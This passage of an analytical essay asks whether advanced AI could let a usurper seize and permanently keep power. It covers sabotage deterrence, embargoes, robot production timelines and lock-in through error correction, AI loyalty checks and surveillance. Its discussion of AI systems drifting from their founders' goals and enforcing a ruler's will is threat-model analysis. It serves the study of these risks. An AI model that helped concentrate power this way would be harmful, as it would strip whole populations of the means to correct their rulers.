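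Suppose that domination by a rival would do a state 100 units of harm, that attacking the rival's AI would bring retaliation doing 20 units of harm, and that the attack would work 80 percent of the time. The state gains from attacking once it thinks the chance that the rival is about to dominate it exceeds 20 / (0.8 × 100), or 25 percent. Just above that threshold, almost three in four of its attacks would hit projects that were not about to dominate it. If attacks work only 40 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 50 percent, so the state makes fewer mistaken attacks, but its threat to attack is also less convincing.

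In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, an AI safety institute, doubts that sabotage could work well enough to be a credible threat, and objects that states have no clear line that would trigger it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage in secret, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

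AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage because a country with sole control of superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence. The case for sabotage therefore depends on how fragile nuclear deterrence is. A state confident that its submarines would survive has less to lose by waiting and less reason to start a war by attacking a data centre.

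Hendrycks and his co-authors want to stop a state from reaching superintelligence. If a usurper's AI can already run an army and a government, sabotage comes too late to prevent the coup, though it could still keep his systems from improving. An attack on his data centres would then also be an attack on his armed forces, and he might respond to it as one. But a coup is easier for foreign states to detect than a better algorithm, unless the usurper keeps the old government in place as a front.

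After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help each government tell an accident from an attack before it retaliates. But exchanging messages would not let either government inspect the other's systems, and after a coup the usurper's staff or AI would be answering the messages.

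### Withholding trade and recognition

Foreign states can hurt a usurper without attacking him, because no country makes everything that advanced AI needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. If one of these countries fell to a coup, the others could stop supplying it.

An export ban on chips works slowly, since the chips a usurper already has will go on running, and it works only while all the sellers enforce it. Smugglers brought fuel into Haiti from the Dominican Republic throughout the embargo. A usurper with the world's best AI could also offer new medicines or weapons to any country that broke the ban, and stop providing AI services to countries that upheld it.

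Refusing to recognise the new ruler is easier and can happen on the first day. Foreign governments can then keep dealing with the deposed president's ambassadors, treat his requests for military help as lawful and freeze the state's assets abroad. Non-recognition could also affect whom law-following AI systems obey. But governments find it hard to keep shunning a state they need. Pakistan under Musharraf went from sanctions to an alliance in two years, and it had far less to offer than the country leading in AI would.

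### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Deterrence, sabotage and embargoes work only while other countries are strong enough to use them. Forethought warns that very rapid AI development might give one country extreme dominance over all others, and that the leaders of a coup there could then ultimately control the rest of the world.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative, Davidson examines how this might happen without a war. Countries that all grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k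 times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster.

Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and growth of 6 percent a year, while all other countries trade as one bloc that starts with 40 percent and growth of 4 percent. By this formula, the leader's share rises to 69 percent after 10 years, 86 percent after 15 and 98 percent after 16.5. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so physical limits must slow growth at some point. If growth started ten times faster, the same change would take about 20 months. Most of the divergence comes near the end, so the other countries might realise late how far they were falling behind.

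The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about 25 percent. Davidson thinks AI could raise that share to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain's rise in the industrial revolution. The leader would also have to do without foreign suppliers, or threaten to. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which still leaves the leader with more than half of the world total.

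Davidson considers copying the most serious objection. Other countries can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the answers the leading country's AI gives. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if American companies lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere.

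A coup could remove this obstacle. A ruler whose obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy could ban exports that an elected government would find hard to stop. But he might also lose his allies. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks a coalition of them is the most likely group to try to outgrow the rest of the world. If the remaining democracies didn't trust him, they could form a bloc without him, leaving him with America's 25 percent share plus whatever AI had added to it.

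Such a bloc would have the same problem as the juntas in the strength model. Davidson notes that if 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. A single country avoids this problem because its government can stop one part from breaking away.

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* deliberately leaves out whether other countries would attack. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argues that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Foreign states would have the whole period of growth to do either, and would still be strong at the start.

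A military route to world control could be faster, but the leader would have to defeat every rival's nuclear deterrent, and would probably need to build thousands of satellites and interceptors first. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms any enemy system. If the leader had one on the day of his coup, and knew that it worked, he could take control of his country and the world at almost the same time. Without one, he might secure power at home within days but still need years to dominate the other nuclear powers.

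## How long factories, chips and electricity hold the rulers back

Anyone who controls a trained AI model can copy it to another data centre in minutes. Robots and power stations take far longer, because somebody has to make the parts, put them together and keep them working. These physical bottlenecks limit how fast a ruler can use AI to gain physical control. Until robots can build and repair other robots, he needs people to make the machines meant to replace his soldiers and workers.

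In the counter-coup example, AI gave the ruler control after six months. Judging by production figures from 2026, this would probably take much longer in a country the size of the United States.

### Robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each type the world makes.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | What a new ruler could use it for |
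|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Eventually, most work that soldiers and workers do |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Patrols and inspections |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Making other machines |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Watching and attacking people |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Very little, since most are vacuum cleaners |

Drones are already plentiful, and the war in Ukraine showed that small workshops can start making them without a purpose-built factory. Drones can follow a car or kill its driver, but they can't search a cellar or restart a pump. For those jobs the ruler would want something like a humanoid robot, which can use buildings and tools designed for people.

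TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* counts more than 22,000 for the same period. Together with 2025 output, these figures mean the world had probably made about 50,000 humanoids by the autumn.

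Hardly any of these humanoid robots could replace a soldier. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted only about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, and The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that many of those went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data. Carmakers were testing a few dozen per plant at most. For 2026, Counterpoint Research says that entertainment, data collection and research still took more than 60 percent of shipments, while TechNode says that industrial and commercial uses took more than 70 percent. They may classify the same robots differently, since a robot that dances in a shopping centre could count as either commercial or entertainment, and neither figure shows that the robots can work unsupervised.

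A usurper in Washington would also have a supply problem, because nearly all humanoids come from China. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought any. They think a rush of demand could raise that limit 10- to 30-fold by 2030, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. But the fastest-growing suppliers are also in China.

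China also has more of the machines that make other machines. Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are arms that stay in one place. China installed 354,000 robots that year, 59 percent of installations worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The United States installed 38,400, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026), which also gives the federation's forecast that worldwide installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is about 7 percent a year, so the industry is not yet planning for explosive growth.

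### Chips and electricity

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. New plants take years to open. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. A usurper who lost access to Taiwan could not keep increasing his computing power at the pace of recent years.

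A ruler who has captured several large data centres might already have enough chips to run a sizeable robot force, provided he can spare them from surveillance, administration and research. If one data-centre chip could run ten robots (an invented figure), a million robots would need 100,000 chips, about as many as a single large data centre held in 2024.

A security force of a million robots wouldn't strain the US electricity grid. If each robot used 500 watts on average, and the computers controlling it used another 500, the force would need one gigawatt. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts on average. However, the robots' charging stations and data centres would depend on the people who run the grid.

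Replacing the whole workforce would take far more electricity. American electricity demand has recently grown by around 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 35 years. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and buyers often wait two years or more for one. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and their consumption had been growing by about 12 percent a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is much more optimistic about growth than most economists, but even he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double once AI can do all human work, and two more to double again.

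### Maintenance

When the United States withdrew its contractors from Afghanistan in 2021, the Afghan air force lost the mechanics who did most of its maintenance. Many of its aircraft stopped flying before Kabul fell that August, even though the pilots were still willing to fight.

No army has run a large fleet of humanoids, so nobody knows how often they would break down. If each robot spent two thirds of its time on duty and needed one hour of a technician's work for every 100 hours on duty, a million robots would be on duty for 112 million hours a week and would need about 28,000 full-time technicians. If each robot lasted three years, the ruler would also need about 330,000 new ones a year to keep the force the same size.

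Those technicians could bargain like the grid engineers in an earlier example, until robots took over the repairs. Robotic arms already help make other robots, but finding a fault in a damaged machine is harder to automate than repeating one step on an assembly line.

### An estimate of the delay

A common rule of thumb is that restoring order in a country in revolt takes 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. For 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, that makes 6.8 million. A ruler who starts with 50,000 capable robots needs 136 times as many, or about seven doublings. That takes about 42 months if the fleet doubles every six months, and about 14 months if it doubles every two.

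The current doubling time for humanoid robots is six months, but doubling a few thousand robots is easier than doubling a few million. Six months is also close to the fastest doubling time that Denain and Rivière found in wartime industries. American production of synthetic rubber in the Second World War grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months, and tank production grew almost as fast. Doubling every two months would multiply output by 64 in a year. None of Denain and Rivière's cases comes close to that, so a scenario that assumes such growth needs a new cause, most plausibly robots building robots.

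Growth can't start until there are factories. Building a new one takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, though American companies have converted car plants in six to ten months. If a ruler spent eight months converting car plants before the two-month doublings began, he would need 22 months instead of 14.

Denain and Rivière's own forecast is a check on the slower figure. They imagine a sudden surge in demand at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If output rose smoothly to 3 million a year, the total over those three years would be only about 3 million. To make 6.8 million in that time, output would have to reach nearly 9 million a year, and the ruler would have to get every robot.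 So 42 months is, if anything, optimistic for factories that people run. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out superintelligent AI directing the work, and they say little about robots building robots.

### Whether a ruler needs 20 per 1,000

The rule goes back to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), an article in the US Army War College's journal. He compared the size of security forces with the population they had to control, because he thought protecting and controlling civilians takes more people than fighting guerrillas. Britain had about 20 security personnel per 1,000 people in Malaya in 1952, with more than 111,000 full-time soldiers, police and constables for a population of 5.5 million. The ratio in Northern Ireland was about the same. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", but in 2006 a US military manual made the figure a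 recommended minimum. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, an army history of seven operations, says the figure rests on questionable assumptions.

The best evidence that denser forces succeed more often comes from *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), which analysed 41 campaigns against insurgents. It estimates that a force of 16 per 1,000 residents succeeds half the time and a force of 40 per 1,000 three quarters of the time. It counts a stalemate as a success and measures density only where the fighting took place. Earlier researchers who used other definitions found no such relationship.

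The delay depends less on the rule than one might expect.

| Security personnel per 1,000 | Where the ratio comes from | Robots for 340 million people | Doublings from 50,000 | Months at six each | Months at two each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | American police in the 1990s | 0.8 million | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 5.7 | Indian forces in Punjab in the 1990s | 1.9 million | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | Malaya and Northern Ireland | 6.8 million | 7 | 42 | 14 |
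| 40 | Three-in-four chance of success in Kneece and colleagues | 13.6 million | 8 | 48 | 16 |

Halving the number of robots a ruler needs shortens the wait by only the time it takes the number of robots to double. At the current pace, even a ruler who needed no more robots than the country had police officers in the 1990s would wait two years.

If a soldier is on duty a third of the time and a robot two thirds, a ruler would need half as many robots as soldiers, or roughly one fewer doubling of the robot force. Deterrence could reduce the number further. American police can manage with 2.3 officers per 1,000 people because few people resist them, and a population that has seen robots fire on a crowd may not resist either.

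The Dupuy Institute, a military research organisation, studied 83 cases and found that the outcome depended on the number of troops per insurgent. Troops almost always won when they outnumbered insurgents by more than 10 to 1. If only 20,000 people took up arms, 200,000 robots would be enough, and the ruler would need two doublings. Quinlivan quotes a British veteran of Malaya who considered such ratios "a dangerous illusion", because troops also have to protect everyone the guerrillas might threaten or recruit. The ruler may not care about protecting people, but he would still have to protect power lines and data centres. AI surveillance would help him find the insurgents and send his robots to the right place, but he couldn't use it to predict how many people will join the insurgency.

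Existing forces would save the ruler little time. If all 1.3 million active American troops and nearly 800,000 police (2.3 per 1,000 residents) obeyed him, robots would have to supply only the remaining 4.7 million. That saves about half a doubling, or three months at the current pace. The troops and police would help him mainly because civilians who see them obeying him will probably think revolt is hopeless. He may then not need 20 per 1,000, but he would be relying on soldiers and police who can still change their minds.

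A usurper also doesn't need to control the whole country at once. At 20 robots per 1,000 residents, 50,000 robots are enough for 2.5 million people, more than three times the population of Washington, D.C. Quinlivan thought an intervening force had to secure the capital quickly or lose its credibility. A usurper could secure the capital with robots on the first day and still depend on human soldiers and police everywhere else for years.

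### Whether machines could build machines fast enough

The strongest case for a shorter wait is the feedback in Davidson's growth model, in which robots and AI build more of themselves. Its proponents call this an industrial explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that output could eventually double every few years or even months. Robots would also get cheaper. Solar panels have fallen in price by about 20 percent each time the total number ever made has doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, their cost would fall by about 97.5 percent as production grew from the paper's rough figure of 100,000 robots ever made to a billion a year, which the paper treats as 16.6 doublings. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to own and operate, and that mass production could bring this below 1 dollar.

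Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers replaced human workers. He starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that an aluminium smelter uses. He adds the robots and computers needed to replace the workers, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. It would double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years when he allows for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. These figures assume 2017 production methods and no new inventions, so better technology could make growth faster.

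But they describe an economy that is already automated. Binder also models the transition from today's economy, and finds that total output would take several years to double for the first time. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction crews, prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might work in factories than before. During his first year or two, a usurper would face voters still complaining about prices, and he would need factory workers more than his predecessor did.

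Forethought's researchers expect a similar order of events. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, machines can reproduce themselves without human help, and the third uses manufacturing with atomic precision. The podcast also considers the case for output doubling every week, but the ruler would have to keep his workers cooperating through the first phase before he could benefit from growth that fast.

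The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step has usually taken decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes can kill people, which would include most of the jobs that matter to a new ruler.

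The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that work that is essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however productive everything else becomes. Similarly, one undone task could stop the whole electricity chain described earlier.

Binder answers that the people whose jobs AI has taken can do the remaining work. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before there were too few workers. That is a good answer over ten years but a poor one in the months after a coup, because a dismissed infantryman can't quickly learn to repair lithography machines and may not want to help. Binder also argues that delays in adopting AI hardly matter, because a few years is small next to the uncertainty about whether artificial general intelligence will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But by the time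 a usurper seizes power, the arrival date is no longer in doubt, and he may not survive a delay of a few years.

Some of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe would also be weaker for a dictator. He could scrap safety rules, ignore accidents and order car companies to make robots, much as wartime governments ordered them to make tanks, but new production lines would still take time to get working. Narayanan and Kapoor are describing ordinary adoption by companies and governments, so their evidence is more useful for judging how automated the state will be when he seizes it than what he could force through afterwards.

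Both sides broadly expect that in the first months after a seizure of power, the ruler would have more capable software every week while people still did nearly all the physical work. By the third or fourth year, however, Binder's ruler could have tens of millions of robots, while Narayanan and Kapoor's would still be trying to get ministries and garrisons to use the AI they had bought. Neither view supports the idea that a ruler who starts without machines could become independent of people in a few weeks.

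### Waiting until the robots exist

A group can avoid all of this by waiting to seize power until other people have automated the systems it needs, like the usurper described earlier. The delay can therefore refute only those versions of the single-step claim in which the group seizes power before the machines are built. In the other versions, the 14 or 42 months pass while the old government is still in office and able to react.

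No group could build enough factories to make 10 million humanoid robots a year without the government noticing. Denain and Rivière estimate that the factories would need about 110 million square feet of space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Some 40,000 people would have to build them, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would work there.

A usurper might not have to wait for factories to build a robot army, because they could already have built the robots for civilian work, in what looked like an economic boom. Suppose 10 million capable robots are stacking shelves and cleaning houses when he gains the power to send them new software. He can copy instructions for guarding a checkpoint to all of them within hours. A count of military robots would leave out most of his army, so it would be more useful for officials to track how many robots any one company, ministry or person can update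 at once. Owners could still unplug their machines, and a shelf-stacking robot might make a poor guard, so he would have fewer than 10 million effective guards.

A force large enough only to take the capital is much easier to hide. At the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière expect from a working humanoid factory, making 1,000 robots a year takes about 11,000 square feet, less than many supermarkets. Building the 6.8 million robots for the whole country in one year would take about 75 million square feet. A group that builds its force in secret is therefore likely to have enough robots to seize power but far too few to do without other people. A group that waits for the boom may have enough for both, but by then generals, rival developers and foreign governments will have had the same years to acquire their own robots.

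## Whether secure control is already permanent control

Francisco Franco ruled Spain from his victory in the civil war in 1939 until he died in November 1975, aged 82. For most of that time nobody in the country could have removed him. In 1969 he named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, and the prince swore loyalty to the principles of Franco's movement. But as king, Juan Carlos appointed a reformist prime minister, Franco's own parliament voted to allow free elections, and Spain held them in June 1977.

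Franco consolidated his power without making it permanent. The strongest version of the single-step claim is that AI would merge these two steps too, so that a ruler whom nobody can unseat this year would already have permanent control.

### What could still end secure rule

Death is the most obvious threat. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that AI could make a regime last almost indefinitely. Its review of why past regimes did not last cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that seems to conflict with Caplan's view. The analysis indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

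Both can be right, because most dictators lose power to other people before they would die of old age. An end to ageing would therefore do little for an ordinary dictator but a lot for one who is already secure against everybody else. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six to seven years. At that rate, a ruler with a 0.4 percent chance of dying in the year he turns 50 would have about a 6.4 percent chance in the year he turns 76.

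A succession can reopen the consolidation phase that the previous ruler had finished, and choosing an heir is a problem even before the ruler dies. If he names one, he gives that person a reason to want him dead, and if he doesn't, his rivals and allies will fight over who replaces him. Mao Zedong died in September 1976. Within a month his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping had outmanoeuvred Hua and begun to dismantle Mao's economic policies. The Kim family has kept power in North Korea through two successions, but Kim Jong Un still had his uncle executed two years after taking over.

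Rulers also change their minds. Chiang Ching-kuo once ran Taiwan's secret police, but as president he tolerated an opposition party and in 1987 lifted martial law after 38 years. Protesters and Washington were also pressing him, so this was not purely a change of heart. A ruler with a robot army would feel less of that pressure. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) accepts that even a world dictator might reflect on his values or give up power, but argues that extensive reflection would become less likely because he would never have to hear an opposing argument.

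The machines could also fail, or gradually come to pursue something other than what he wanted. A foreign rival could overtake him, and an asteroid or a volcano could destroy the places his rule depends on.

### Low risk over a long time

Even if all these dangers together give the regime only a 1 percent chance of ending each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

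| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 37 percent | 0.004 percent | Practically none |
| 0.01 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | Practically none |
| One in 100 million | Almost certain | Almost certain | 99 percent |

A regime with a 1 percent risk of losing power each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years, about as long as the Soviet Union existed. The Tokugawa shoguns kept branches of the family in reserve to supply an heir when the main line failed, banned Christianity and kept most foreigners out. They ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, and an even chance of lasting those 265 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.26 percent. Both regimes were unusually durable, so a typical autocracy faces a much higher risk. At 0.01 percent, a regime would have an even chance of lasting nearly 7,000 years, which is longer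 than people have had writing, and no known autocracy has been that secure.

The risk may also change with age. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study of 324 premodern states led by Marten Scheffer, found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. Ancient kingdoms are a loose guide to an automated state, but a stable first decade is weak evidence that a state will still be stable in its second century. A state can also last without remaining what its founders wanted. Some societies in the study survived their crises and lasted far longer than the rest, but a researcher quoted by the University of Exeter says that they had to remake themselves to survive.

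To get from a yearly risk of 1 percent to 0.01 percent, a ruler would have to cut every cause of that risk to a few thousandths of a percent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that death and quarrels among heirs account for 0.5 points of the 1 percent, foreign rivals for 0.2, changes of mind for 0.2 and failing AI for 0.1. A ruler who stops ageing and needs no heirs still faces a risk of 0.5 percent a year, which is fifty times too high and gives him a 61 percent chance of lasting a century. If he also defeats every rival and never changes his mind, the remaining 0.1 percent risk of the AI failing gives him a 90 percent chance of lasting a century but only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

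### How AI could keep a set of goals in force

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could reduce nearly all these risks. Their argument begins with a record of what the founders wanted.

Constitutions and scriptures can preserve instructions for centuries, but they can't answer new questions. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a technology they never imagined. A regime with AGI could store a mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, officials (human or machine) could start up the stored mind and ask it.

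Stored data can decay, so the regime would use error correction. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each piece of data and use the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With nine copies, it is wrong about once in 80 million. Engineers have more efficient codes, and they can protect calculations similarly by running each step on several machines.

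The nine copies would not fail independently if they were all in one building, because a single fire could destroy them all. The regime would therefore spread them around the world, along with everything else it needed to rebuild itself. Then only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently wrecking civilisation. At that rate, which is one in a million a year, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years is only 37 percent. But the worst asteroid impacts and eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sun and kills crops. Machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could survive until the sky cleared.

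The regime then needs somebody to act on the stored goals. If AI systems do all the essential work, no human successor has to take over the army or the treasury, and the systems can copy themselves instead of growing old. *Persistent Path-Dependence* imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But *AGI and Lock-in*, in its discussion of brain copies, points out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others, as rival heirs might. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that newly designed AI systems, built to care about the institution's goals and not about themselves, would give a founder more control.

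That requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to build. The authors think a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem than today's developers do. It could manage with AI of roughly human ability. It could put enormous effort into studying each system, because it would have banned any faster, less careful competitor. And it might accept a system that shared most of its founder's values if the alternative was a succession of human heirs who might share fewer of them.

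An AI system that starts out loyal may drift as it learns. Suppose a founder orders that only citizens may own land, and two centuries later most of the population consists of digital minds. A system that decides they count as citizens may have changed its values, or it may have applied the old ones correctly to a new world. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting up several fresh copies of the original system, giving them the facts in different orders and comparing their answers. If the answers differ, the regime can choose a safe, unadventurous option. It can also frequently reset the systems that do routine work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that continually replaces its whole AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model.

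Majority votes and resets work well against random changes but less well against a mistake in the original, which every copy shares. A regime could test its systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings, but both methods might miss a flaw that appears only in situations nobody can simulate. *AGI and Lock-in* does not claim to rule out every source of drift. It treats the preservation of information and the defence against disruption as solid parts of its argument, and the loyalty of AI systems over time as somewhat less certain.

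A sufficiently frightened regime could avoid the remaining risk by blocking new ideas and technology. It could forbid philosophy that might destabilize its systems and, at the extreme, halt technological progress. Japan's rulers tried a mild form of this and almost completely suppressed guns, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and they had to rearm. The shogunate fell 15 years later. Stagnation reduces the risk of drift but raises the risk from outsiders, so it is safe only for a regime with no outsiders to fear.

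### What the ruler still has to build

The claim about millions of years therefore has a demanding condition. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have set up the institution and given it the means to defend itself, or it dominates the world uncontested. The paper also assumes AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and adds that highly stable institutions might not be feasible as soon as such AI exists. (It sets aside alien civilisations, which it does not expect anyone to meet for a very long time.)

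A usurper who has just captured one state would have some of this on the first day.

| What permanent rule needs | What the seizure may give him | What he still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that AI can apply to new cases | The power to give orders himself | Decide what he wants to preserve and train a system to judge by it |
| Forces that enforce those goals after him | Machines that obey him | Make them obey the stored goals instead |
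| Protection from disasters | The data centres he captured | Build distant copies with their own power and defences |
| A check on drift | Some monitoring | Preserve tested originals and use them to check later systems |
| Freedom from outside interference | Control of one state | Dominate the other powers or hold them off indefinitely |

Controlling the world is a separate problem with its own delays, but *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that a country could keep its share of the world without ruling the rest if defence became much easier than attack and stayed so. Past periods when defence had the advantage ended when somebody invented better weapons, so the advantage would have to last until there was nothing important left to invent.

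Constant surveillance might also take time to become affordable. *AGI and Lock-in* considers assigning a loyal AI system to watch each person at all times, and estimates that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent in 2022. For 340 million people, that comes to roughly 30 trillion dollars a year, about the entire output of the American economy. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to 1 percent of output in about 8 to 26 years, though AGI could speed this up. The authors also think that watching everyone would be far more than necessary, and that a dominant regime might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from escaping into space.

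The transfer of obedience is harder for a different reason. As long as the machines obey the ruler personally, he can change their goals whenever he likes, and so can anyone who deceives him, drugs him or inherits his password. If he makes the machines obey a fixed set of goals, he has to give up the power to overrule them while he is still alive, which many rulers would hate. He would also have to be right about what he wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI could enforce commitments indefinitely, even after the people who made them came to regret them.

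The ruler could compromise by keeping control for life and having an AI system with fixed goals take over when he dies. He would then need no human heirs, but he could still change his mind while alive, and he would never see the system rule without him. If he did not age, he would not need the handover, but his own judgement would remain a weak point for as long as he lived. *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, so he could make himself unable to doubt, though he would have to choose that too.

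### Almost at once, or a separate project

A defender of the single-step claim can say that even if all this isn't in place immediately after the coup, the AI that took the country will do the remaining work quickly and well, for a ruler nobody can interrupt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that some of the tools that concentrate power, such as loyal automated armies, also help to preserve the values of whoever holds it. A ruler with superintelligent advisers could also ask them how to stay in power forever.

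*Persistent Path-Dependence* makes the strongest version of this argument, which it calls "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government first make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those to secure another 40. Their control could become irreversible long before anyone had built the means to rule permanently.

Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage is twice as long as the last, and each has a 90 percent chance of success. Seven stages cover 1,270 years, and the chance of completing them all is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. With further stages that chance shrinks towards zero, even though the yearly risk keeps falling. Now suppose the chance of failure halves at each stage, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. The chance of never failing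 settles at about 81 percent. So for escape velocity, each period of security must be longer than the last, and the ruler's chance of failing in each period must also fall quickly enough. Better AI might make failures of succession and surveillance rarer at that rate, but it is harder to see why the ruler's chance of changing his mind should keep halving.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* says that a feature of the future becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. By that standard, a coup could lock in a ruler's values on the first day if an informed observer could predict that he would later build the machinery to entrench them. Entrenchment itself begins only once that machinery exists. That prediction can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, as Franco's was.

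Another reason to treat entrenchment as a separate project is that those who argue lock-in is possible leave parts of their case open. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this century may be the most important in history, and called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, and Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had linked to, is one of its authors. But the paper mostly argues that very long-lasting institutions are feasible. It discusses only briefly whether anyone would choose to build one, and allows that almost nobody might want an institution they could never change.

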